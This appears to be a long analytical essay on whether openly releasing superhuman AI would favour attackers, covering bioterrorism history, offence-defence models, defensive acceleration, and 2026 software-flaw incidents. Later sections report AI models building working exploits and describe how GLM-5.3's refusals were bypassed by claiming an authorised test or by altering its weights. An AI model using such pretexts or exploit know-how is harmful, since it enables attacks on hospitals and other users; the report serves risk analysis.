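The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is an example of a group with an apocalyptic motive and unusual ability. It began in 1987 and had over 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with considerable expertise in science and technology. According to Nielsen, its leaders at first predicted that a nuclear war would destroy most of humanity in 1997 and that their followers would survive. After failing to win political power in 1990, they tried to cause the apocalypse themselves. They worked on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons, and bought a sheep station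 in Australia to look for uranium. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend as saying that police found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. The cult carried out several attacks, which killed dozens of people and affected thousands.

Aum Shinrikyo is good evidence that some people want to cause a catastrophe and that educated people can be among them. Yet the group had money, scientists and poison and still fell far short of its aims. An AI might have corrected its technical mistakes, though estimating how many more people would have died would require examining why each attack fell short. Most members did not know about the weapons, and an AI could also have given the leaders expertise without their having to tell more people.

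The wider record seems reassuring at first. Alexander reports in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks is zero. The list leaves out people the police caught before any release. He adds that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale to very large numbers of victims.

However, the risk can be high even if the median is zero. If 1% of attempts killed millions and the rest killed nobody, the median would be zero, but ten attempts a year would carry about a 10% annual risk. A short record can't rule out much higher success rates either. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 30 attempts in a row would still fail about 4% of the time. It would take about 300 failures in a row to cast similar doubt on a 1% success rate. All of these attackers worked without a superhuman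 AI, so their failures are better evidence about the risk today than after a release.

The record is even less useful for estimating how many people would try. Someone who wants to cause a massacre but doesn't know how may never make an attempt that anyone could count. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and Bostrom thinks one spectacular attack would give other people the idea.

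Alexander nevertheless expects society to have time to react. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have caused one casualty will cause two. He thinks a government would then panic and ban open-weight models. He thinks the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving fast, so nobody may attempt an attack while the effect is still small. He considers this a real risk but expects hacking alone to alarm the public.

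His argument depends on gradual progress. If a superhuman AI were released to everyone at once, any warning would have to come from earlier attacks with weaker models, and a ban after the first serious attack would come too late to recall the weights.

### Whether recipes for ruin exist

If no cheap method of mass destruction exists, the success rate is close to zero and the number of attackers hardly matters. Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about whether such a method exists. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, introduced the term "recipe for ruin" for a method that is simple, easy to carry out and almost impossible to govern, and that could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage. Bostrom's hypothesis is broader, because his black ball could also be an expensive technology that only states can afford.

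Later that year, Nielsen (2023) named the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments remain as weak as they are now. Nielsen sees the two hypotheses as ends of a range, with many positions in between.

Many people who lean towards the friendly end feel that immense destruction must require large resources. Nielsen answers with the example of fire, which one person can start for nothing and which can cause many deaths and billions of dollars in damage. In 2014, fire cost the United States about 1.9% of national output, made up of $55 billion in losses and $273 billion spent on protection. The example shows that harm can be far out of proportion to effort. It also shows that a society can live with an easy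 means of destruction, despite heavy losses and spending on protection, because a single fire usually burns out or is put out by firefighters before it destroys a country.

He makes a similar point with figures for nuclear weapons. The energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, but the main expense is producing the material. Before the 1930s, nobody had reason to suspect such an explosion was possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and called himself an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

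Nielsen thinks the fact that neither nature nor human accident has hit on an easy recipe for catastrophe is weak evidence that none exists. Even water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of them, whereas someone who understands the chemistry can search where a dangerous arrangement is likely to be. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and a strong spark to start a fire that consumed everything in its path.

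These examples show that a civilisation could be in danger without knowing it, but not that ours is. Experience with homemade nuclear weapons somewhat supports the friendly view. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said in a 1974 book that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. His remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the plutonium or uranium is still so hard to get. An AI that found an easier way to make the material, or a weapon that did not need it, would remove that obstacle.

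Nielsen had become more definite by the time of *Which Future?* (2026), where he calls it "very likely" that superhuman AI will find recipes for ruin. He prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten the human species. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He believes that smaller groups could now plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction for much less money. He admits that people's judgements on this depend heavily on their training, and that a few examples seldom change them.

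Some answers to Nielsen accept that recipes may exist but dispute his conclusions. One such answer is that people have often foreseen dangers. Physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction before they discovered fission, and biologists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone had made them. A superhuman AI should be even better at this, and its developer could train it to refuse to work on the dangers it foresees. That might protect the users of a hosted service, but it would do little after an open-weight release, since users can cheaply train the refusals away.

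Nielsen thinks the sceptics' best reply is that societies normally allow innovation and deal with problems as they appear. For every failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of cases in which this has worked. He expects it to keep working in the short term, but doubts whether institutions could keep up once AI speeds up research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, possibly including new weapons of mass destruction. They illustrate the pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten, which would leave about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb.

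## How the balance changes when attackers and defenders improve together

Faster research would produce new defences as well as new weapons, and a release to everyone at once would give both sides better tools on the same day. Even if both become ten times more capable, one side may gain an advantage, because k, the number of units a defender needs to hold off one unit of attack, probably changes in several kinds of conflict as both sides grow. The earlier calculation with 100,000 organisations left this out by treating k as constant. Growth that favours attackers at first can favour defenders later.

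### What the balance measures

Political scientists first used the idea of an offence-defence balance to ask how easily one state could seize another's territory. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define it in a way that also covers cyberattacks. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and F(A, D) the success the attacker can expect, such as the amount of territory an army captures. For a chosen level of success S*, the balance is

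k(D) = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

A higher k means an easier attack. If an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, k is one third. Some older definitions implied that the same attacker would need $6 million against a defender who had spent $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe see no reason to assume this, so they let k vary with D, the defender's investment. They also propose a second measure, which tracks how well the attacker does as both investments grow and the ratio between them stays fixed. This measure suits a simultaneous release, where the same AI improves both sides' tools.

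The balance also depends on what the attacker wants. The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risk, gives the example of a mountainous country with a small population. An invader might have to spend three times as much as the defender to take half the territory, but only as much as the defender to take all of it, because the defenders would have to spread out. Each kind of attack therefore has its own balance, and a single figure for "AI" or "biology" would mean little.

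The total harm is the number of attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success, and none of the figures above measures it. Suppose criminals try to extort money from hospitals 1,000 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The annual loss is $50 million. An AI then makes both attack and defence ten times cheaper. If the hospitals keep the same protection for less money and the criminals make 10,000 attempts, the loss rises to $500 million, although k has not changed.

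Harm can also fall as attack gets easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, since they then need large armies to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less damaging. This result depends on states that can deter each other, so we can infer little from it about someone who wants destruction for its own sake.

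Writers often mix up these quantities. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the term, including how stable a conflict is, how difficult attacks are, and how much damage they do. It doubts that deciding which side the balance favours is very useful, because the aim is to move it towards defence in either case. That is reasonable advice for a government choosing what to fund, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know which way the release would move the balance.

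### Attack first, defence later

A country that can afford a wall along only half of its border gains little from it, because an invader can go through the gap. If the country doubles its spending and closes the gap, the wall becomes far more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built on part of its eastern border. France did not extend them along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 invasion plan exploited this. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have done better.

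Their model of an invasion shows the same effect. An attacker can strike at any of ten places along a front, and needs twice the defender's strength at a place to break through there. At most one unit of troops can fight effectively at each place. The defender spreads his troops evenly because he doesn't know where the attack will come, while the attacker concentrates his. With one unit on each side, the attacker meets only a tenth of a unit and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units on each side, he gets 1.2 through. With four he gets 0.8 through, and with five he gets none, because the defender now has half a unit at every place and the attacker cannot fit in enough troops to break through.

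Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and also see it in the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. The Allies misled the Germans about where they would land, which forced the defenders to spread out, but the Allies still suffered several times the Germans' casualties. If both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans could have comfortably defended every plausible beach, since the Allies already had congestion on one of their landing beaches. If both sides had had much smaller forces, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything.

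Four conditions together are enough to produce the pattern:

- A defender who covers a point as fully as possible can hold it.

- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point this fully.

- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point where he is much stronger.

- An attack that fails everywhere does almost no harm, while success at a single point does some.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, each interceptor has an even chance of destroying its target, and every missile that gets past them hits. On average, 2.5 out of 10 missiles hit, and 25 out of 100. Growth on both sides favours the attacker at every scale, because interceptors would get in one another's way if the ship tried to surround itself with them. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate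 and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible but far from certain that large enough swarms could close off the air around a target.

The paper leaves deceptive emails and pathogens to future work. Deceptive emails may behave like missiles. If a hospital's filters and staff together miss one message in 10,000, an attacker who sends a hundred times as many messages will succeed a hundred times as often. The hospital would need better filters to offset this. Adding more filters of the same kind would help only if they caught messages that the existing ones missed.

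### A pool of 1,000 flaws

Zero-days fit the pattern well. A zero-day is a software flaw that a program's makers and users do not know about, so an attacker who finds one can use it before it is fixed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a program has a fixed number of flaws, both sides search independently, and the attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has missed. With ten flaws, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 zero-days when each side finds one flaw, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten.

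The following version is an illustration with invented numbers. Its searches are random, so either side can come across the same flaw repeatedly. Let V be the number of flaws, and let a be the attackers' effort, measured as the average number of times they come across each flaw. They miss any given flaw with probability e^(−a). Let d be the defenders' effort, measured in the same way but counting only repairs that users have installed. The expected number of flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not fixed is

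V(1 − e^(−a))e^(−d)

With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Flaws attackers find | Share of these that remain unfixed | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 90% | 86 |
| 0.69 | 498 | 50% | 250 |
| 3 | 950 | 5% | 47 |
| 5 | 993 | 0.7% | 7 |

Attackers do best when each side finds half the flaws, so the effect of a better AI depends on the starting point. If both sides start at 0.05, a tenfold improvement raises the number of usable flaws from 46 to 239. If they start at 0.5, the same improvement cuts the number from 239 to 7. We can't tell which case applies to a real program without knowing how many flaws it contains, including those nobody has found.

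Defenders do much worse if users are slow to install repairs. Suppose the attackers' effort is 3, but delays keep the defenders' effective effort at 1.5. Attackers can then use 212 flaws instead of 47.

Seven usable flaws are also more than enough for an attacker who needs only one. In this example, effort on both sides has to reach about 7 before the expected number of usable flaws falls below one, and even then attackers have a 60% chance of having at least one. That chance falls to 1% when effort on both sides reaches about 11.5.

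Defenders can compensate by making an intruder get past several obstacles. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models each obstacle as a race between the intruder getting past and the defenders detecting him. The results are very sensitive to speed. If there are ten obstacles and the defenders have an even chance of winning the race at each one, about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If the defenders detect intruders twice as fast, their chance at each obstacle rises to two in three (assuming that detection and progress both happen at random times), and only one attack in 59,000 succeeds. Attackers would have to make almost 60 times as many attempts to offset the change. Attackers would benefit in the same way if they became twice as fast, and according to the paper, it is hard to say which side AI will speed up more, since many methods of attack and defence are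 already fast.

### When the pool is not fixed

Programmers keep adding flaws to software. Suppose they add 100 a month, and attackers and defenders each take a month on average to find any one of them. Attackers find half of the new flaws first, and at any moment they know of about 50 that nobody has fixed. If both sides become ten times faster, attackers still find half of the new flaws first, but defenders fix each of those about three days later on average, so attackers have about five to use at any moment. If AI also leads programmers to write ten times as much code of the same quality, attackers again have about 50. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win decisively only if defenders find most of the flaws and do so faster than new ones appear. Murphy and Stone cite a prediction that AI will lead to more numerous and complex products to defend, but will also help people design them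 with fewer weaknesses.

The pool of flaws may also be so large that neither side comes close to finding them all. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker has probably not found the same one, so attackers lose little when it is repaired. If each side finds 1,000 flaws in a pool of a million, they will have about one in common, and the attackers can still use the other 999. The most sophisticated study that Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported Rescorla's claim but did not settle it. In their own model, his claim holds at low levels of investment.

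Releasing the AI to everyone at once might weaken this objection, because everyone would search for flaws with the same model. Copies of one model may well find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours defenders. If the overlap were complete, attackers with no more computing power than the defenders would find only flaws that the defenders had also found. The defenders would still have to search the same programs at least as early as the attackers did, and install the repairs.

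Some machines cannot receive repairs, perhaps because the manufacturer has closed. For these, d stays at zero however good the defenders' AI becomes. In the example with 1,000 flaws, the number attackers can use against such a machine rises from 95 at an effort of 0.1 to 993 at an effort of 5. Its owner can only disconnect it, replace it, or put other protection in front of it.

### The weakest member and the best

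Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants to fix a program as a single defender, so their analysis leaves out organisations that lag behind and invest almost nothing in defence.

How much one careless member of a group matters depends on the kind of defence, a distinction the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew in 1983. If each family on a low-lying island builds the sea wall along its own land, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough to stop it, so the best shot determines the result.

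Suppose there are 100 defenders. If every one of them has to succeed and each has a 99% chance, the whole defence holds only 37% of the time. If one success is enough, a 5% chance each gives a 99.4% chance overall. (Both figures assume that the defenders succeed or fail independently.)

Finding a flaw in shared software depends mostly on the best defender, since one researcher's discovery can lead to a repair for everyone. Designing a vaccine is similar. Installing the repair depends more on the worst defender when machines trust one another, because an intruder who gets into the most neglected computer in a hospital may be able to reach the rest. Giving everyone a superhuman AI would quickly improve whatever depends on the best defender, but it would improve what depends on the worst only if that defender used it. If 99 of a hospital's 100 departments became impossible to break into and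 the last still let in one intruder in five, the hospital as a whole would still let in one in five.

The hospital can change which case it is in by cutting the neglected department's computers off from the others, so that an intruder who breaks in there can reach only that department's computers. A country has fewer such options in a pandemic, though it can close its borders for a time.

### Knowledge that defenders cannot use

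Releasing the AI to everyone at once would also make public a great deal of knowledge that it could supply on request. Security researchers often publish the flaws they find, sometimes after giving the software's makers time to prepare a fix, and this has encouraged AI researchers to think that openness favours defence. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) agree that openness often favours defence in software, but argue that the AI field cannot assume this is true of its own research.

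The effect of publishing dangerous knowledge depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible once people know about the danger, and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway. In software, both considerations tend to favour publication, because the maker of a program can fix a flaw, and criminals searching the same code may already have found it. If the AI instead describes a way to make a virus more infectious, attackers might not otherwise have discovered it for decades. Publication would help them at once, but would help defenders only after they had developed and distributed a vaccine or treatment.

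What a tool's makers intended is weak evidence of whether it will help defenders more than attackers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that programs for detecting software flaws can help both defenders and criminals. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

### The evidence from history

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that new technology changes the balance much. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. People in the 1970s would probably have expected attackers to overwhelm everyone else if they had known that any terrorist would one day carry more computing power in a pocket than IBM had ever produced. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable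 rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok also finds almost no long-run trend in the share of people killed in war between 1400 and 2013, even though weapons advanced from swords to nuclear bombs. He suggests that this is because attackers have to defend themselves too, since invaders must hold the territory they conquer and hackers must protect their own secrets.

There are well-known exceptions. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could break their walls. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention that European powers entered the First World War without recognising how far machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened the defence, and tanks later helped attackers again.

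Deaths in war are also a poor measure of the balance, because they depend on how often states fight and what they fight over as well as on how easily an attack succeeds. If attack becomes easier, threatened states may arm or form alliances, and the number of deaths may stay the same. Similarly, the damage from hacking may have stayed tolerable because companies spent more on security. If so, we can't infer much from that about what would happen if attackers improved faster than companies could respond.

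Tabarrok's explanation fits states better than individuals. Someone who expects to die in his own attack has nothing to defend, and automatic weapons and explosives have greatly increased the number of people he can kill. Tabarrok does establish that a technology can improve enormously and still leave society about as safe as before, and that people who consider only what an attacker could do are likely to predict disasters that never come. But in none of his examples did everyone receive expert-level help on the same day, so they can't show how quickly defenders would adapt to that.

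### Defensive acceleration

People can try to change the balance deliberately. In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", in which the d stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential progress. It aims to speed up protective technologies more than those that help to harm people, without giving control to a central authority. Buterin argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, and gives Switzerland as an example. Where attack is easy, he expects constant conflict until some protector takes over permanently.

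His follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), describes how this might work in a pandemic in 2042. In this scenario, buildings already have ventilation and air filters. A day after scientists sequence the virus, people can download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine at any modern medical facility follow within weeks. About 60% of people wear masks when the testers beep and stay at home when they test positive. Together with the filters, these precautions bring transmission below one new infection per case, and the outbreak ends within two months. The filters are especially valuable because they work before anyone identifies the pathogen, which leaves no exposure window.

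Buterin's plan suits releasing the AI to everyone at once in one respect, because he wants defences that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", and the good guys would have no better AI than anyone else. But air filters and secure software take years to install, so most would have to be in place before the release.

Buterin calls a version of this objection the most compelling one he received. His critics expected AI of roughly human ability within about three years and superintelligence three years later, which would leave too little time to build good defences unless somebody also slows down the dangerous work. In reply, he favours making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. He also suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment an AI takes over, which would give a hospital, for example, a financial reason to secure its machines.

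If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Large AI chips could require weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. Such a cut would slow both an attacker who had downloaded a superhuman model and the defenders using their own copies. It would help defenders most where their remaining work was physical, such as fitting filters or making vaccine.

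Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, likes Buterin's vision but asks who would pay for it. People can benefit from safety without paying for it, so markets supply too little. For example, the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Nielsen also expects it to be hard to decide which technologies are defensive, since countries with nuclear weapons have often called them defensive.

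The Course Correct objects that a defence against one threat can make another worse. In its example, Countryland fortifies its borders against invasion. A neighbour has a stockpile of biological weapons, which it had not used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The fortifications now block that spread, so the neighbour can use the weapons with less risk to itself. The example is contrived, but missile defences raise a similar and more familiar worry, because a state that expects to survive retaliation may be more willing to strike first.

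The blog also shows why better defences may not keep the peace between states. Suppose that for every $1 million a rival spends, a country needs $3 million to attack successfully or $6 million to defend itself. Attacking costs half as much as defending, so the country is tempted to attack. The cost of defence would have to fall by at least half to remove that temptation. The blog concludes that alliances and capable institutions matter more than inventions, but accepts that defensive technology is promising against some threats, particularly in biology.

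The most serious objection, which resembles Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem", is that one cheap weapon with no defence would defeat the whole strategy. An attacker could also release two pathogens together and overwhelm hospitals that had prepared for one. Some critics conclude that a central authority must control the most dangerous abilities before anyone else obtains them. Buterin replies to such proposals that central authorities are often dangerous themselves, and that any safety law would probably exempt the armed forces, which he considers the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe. Pilz and colleagues warn that the spread of capable models may pose an unacceptable risk in fields that strongly favour attack, such as biotechnology, but they do not propose a central authority.

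Defences are still worth building despite this objection. Filters that stopped nine in ten attempted pandemics would offset a tenfold rise in attempts, even if a few attacks still succeeded. But they would not help against a weapon that did not spread through the air. Nielsen considers d/acc very sensible if no recipes for ruin exist, but only a good start if they do, because the only protection against such a recipe may be that nobody knows it. It would be hard to keep a recipe unknown once anyone could ask a superhuman AI to look for one.

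## Software attacks and software repair

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow) and reach a machine that still has the flaw. Defenders also have to find the flaw, then write a repair and install it on every affected machine. A superhuman AI could do much of the technical work for either side within hours, so the outcome would depend more on the steps that still require people to act.

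On 21 October 2026, for example, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released repairs for two flaws. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take over a web server without a password. Amazon then discovered that somebody had tried to use them on 17 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

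Suppose a hospital installed the repair on its website at 14:00 UTC on 24 October. If the attack of 17 October worked, the hospital's exposure window, the time between a working attack and a defence in place, was about seven days. The patch gap is the part of that window after the fix becomes visible. The timeline in Fastly's *PHP2Shell* shows that the security company Chainguard published software containing the fix at 07:41 on 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed time, so the hospital's patch gap was three days and six hours.

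The patch gap is dangerous because a fix shows attackers where to look. They can compare the old program with the new one to work out what was wrong. This used to take scarce experts weeks or months. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited.

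### Finding the flaw

AI has greatly reduced the work of searching code for flaws. Before the release of Firefox 148 in February 2026, Anthropic used Claude to scan nearly 6,000 files of the browser's code and sent 112 separate reports to its maker, Mozilla. Mozilla fixed most of the problems in that release. While Anthropic's staff were still confirming and reporting the first flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged the staff to send all their findings in bulk without checking each one.

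An attacker can run the same search and has less work to do in checking the results. He needs only one flaw he can exploit and can ignore the doubtful ones, while Mozilla has to look at every report that might be serious.

@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) reports that a developer noticed signs of one of the PHP flaws in 2024 while fixing problems from a security audit. Nobody knew of a way to attack it, so the developers dealt with clearer problems first. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a way to run code on a server through the same underlying fault. OpenAI independently reported the fault that day, and on 24 August Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another way to attack. The researchers used AI tools including Claude Mythos, while people assessed the reports and decided on the repair.

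Three reports in two weeks suggest that capable models examining the same code may find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that such overlap favours defenders if they search early enough, but it also makes secrecy less reliable. The PHP developers kept the flaws confidential for 71 days while they prepared a repair, which is safe only if no attacker finds them in that time. If everyone had the same superhuman AI, an attacker could find the same flaws on the same day as a defender. The PHP reports are limited evidence for this, because Calif was working with OpenAI's models and the developers already knew about part of the problem.

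It is also unclear how the attacker of 17 October learned of the flaws. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* points out that there is no evidence AI explains it. Somebody may have leaked the information. Attackers also exploited unannounced flaws before the models of 2026. Techzine's *Citrix and Cisco attacks discovered via Amazon honeypot* describes a group that exploited flaws in Citrix and Cisco network products in 2025 before either company had announced them.

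### From a flaw to a working exploit

Many flaws only crash a program, and turning a crash into control of the machine is usually much harder. The models of 2026 improved most at this step. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen tests, most of them on building exploits, and concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance. Anthropic gave vetted defenders access to this model through Project Glasswing before releasing anything comparable to the public.

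Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how quickly AI could turn published repairs into exploits. They gave six Claude models 18 security repairs to the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages. Each model could see what the repair changed and test its work on the versions from before and after it, but had no internet access or private bug reports. Each model had three attempts per repair to produce a crash, and three more to turn the crash into an exploit. To pass, an exploit had to read a secret file on the unrepaired version and fail on the repaired one.

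Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of the 18 repairs and working exploits for 8. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The best of the other models, Opus 4.8, produced crashes for 11 and exploits for 2. These repairs reached users in a release a median of 19 days after appearing in Mozilla's public code. An attacker with Mythos Preview could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before most users could get the repair.

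The researchers then tried 21 flaws in Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so Mythos Preview had to work from the compiled program. It still caused crashes through 18 of the flaws within six hours. It also built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. None of the other models built one. An extortionist who used one of these exploits against 1,000 hospitals would pay about $2 per hospital for it.

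An exploit is only part of an attack. The Windows flaws were useful only to somebody who already had a limited account on the machine. The Firefox exploits ran against one component outside the browser, so they didn't have to get past the sandbox, which keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. Xiao and colleagues also note that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

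Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards that would have blocked an ordinary customer's requests. GLM-5.3's weights, however, are public. Its developer, Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses outside China), delayed publishing them by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3, and Kumari (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took control of 4 of 100 programs, while its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 took control of none.

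In other sessions, researchers worked alongside the model. One researcher spent less than an hour of his time while GLM-5.3 worked for about a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. A smaller version of the model built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

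GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to prevent misuse. The model refused a direct malicious request, but complied 64% of the time when the researchers claimed to be running an authorised security test. After the researchers altered its weights to weaken its refusals, the refusal rate on two of three sets of harmful requests fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%. Other developers published similarly altered versions within days of the model's launch.

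Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3 and wants governments to test open models, so it has a stake in these findings. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached broadly similar conclusions. The best closed models had also improved by then. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security* lists ExploitBench scores, with partial credit for incomplete exploits, of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

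### Epoch AI's test on Firefox and Chrome

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on complete, current browsers. For Firefox, Epoch AI told the model which version to attack and gave it the changes Mozilla had published since that version's release. The model had to identify which changes fixed security flaws and choose flaws it could exploit. It then had to build an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and read a file from the user's computer when the user opened a web page.

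GLM 5.3 found and exploited vulnerabilities in all six Firefox releases that Epoch AI tried, dating from 17 September to 26 October 2026. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* (2026) puts the computing cost at about $1,000 per test. The same attempt on Chrome failed even after Epoch AI spent about $100,000, according to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

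The six successes are less independent than they look. Published repairs gave the model only part of each attack. To escape the sandbox, it used an unpublished flaw, apparently rediscovering the same one each time. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. That repair would have blocked all six attacks, though the model might have found another way out.

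The failure on Chrome shows that careful engineering can still defeat an AI that is very good at building exploits. It is weaker evidence about a superhuman AI, because GLM-5.3 could already exploit many known flaws in one component of Chrome, and a stronger model might find the missing steps.

### Millions of attempts and a few confirmed break-ins

The computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan recounts that several serious flaws became public within a week of one another, and that security specialists began to call the month "Black October". The security firm Hacktron later looked into what attackers had done with the flaws. In the table, Brotli is Google's software for compressing data, Plex is a media server that many people run at home, and GitLab is a service where programmers store their code.

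| Flaw | Repair available | First reported attack attempt | Reported break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | 17 October | 24 firewalls, and a server that managed them |
| Brotli | 21 October | 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency lists it as exploited, with few details |
| Plex | Early August | 17 October | Yes, but nobody has published a count |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | 12 October | 20 October | None confirmed |
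| GitLab, later flaw | 21 October | None | None |

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts on the PHP flaws in the ten hours before the announcement. There were tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions. These figures overstate the number of attacks, because many organisations were scanning their own servers. Fastly, which provides a similar service, recorded about 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws. About a third were labelled as defensive checks, though an attacker could use such a label as a disguise.

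Researchers took longer to establish whether any attempt had worked. Sophos, a security company, reported a successful break-in but withdrew the report on 22 October after finding only scans and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Palo Alto Networks' research team withdrew a claim that attackers had breached a European government through the flaws. On 24 October a researcher at Perplexity, an AI company, saw intruders run commands on three decoy servers. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* notes that he had set up these servers to be easy to attack.

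The best-documented real break-ins began on 23 October, two days after the repair. Attackers found 19,000 firewalls reachable from the internet, selected 240 vulnerable ones in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and took control of 24. One victim was an organisation linked to the US government. The security firm Dream, which investigated, told Cybernews that only about 10% of attempts succeeded (*China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*). The attackers also needed a second flaw, in Linux, which had been public since May. They had installed AI tools, but Dream had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

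About three weeks after the repair, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, although more may be discovered. Some experts thought the threat had been exaggerated.

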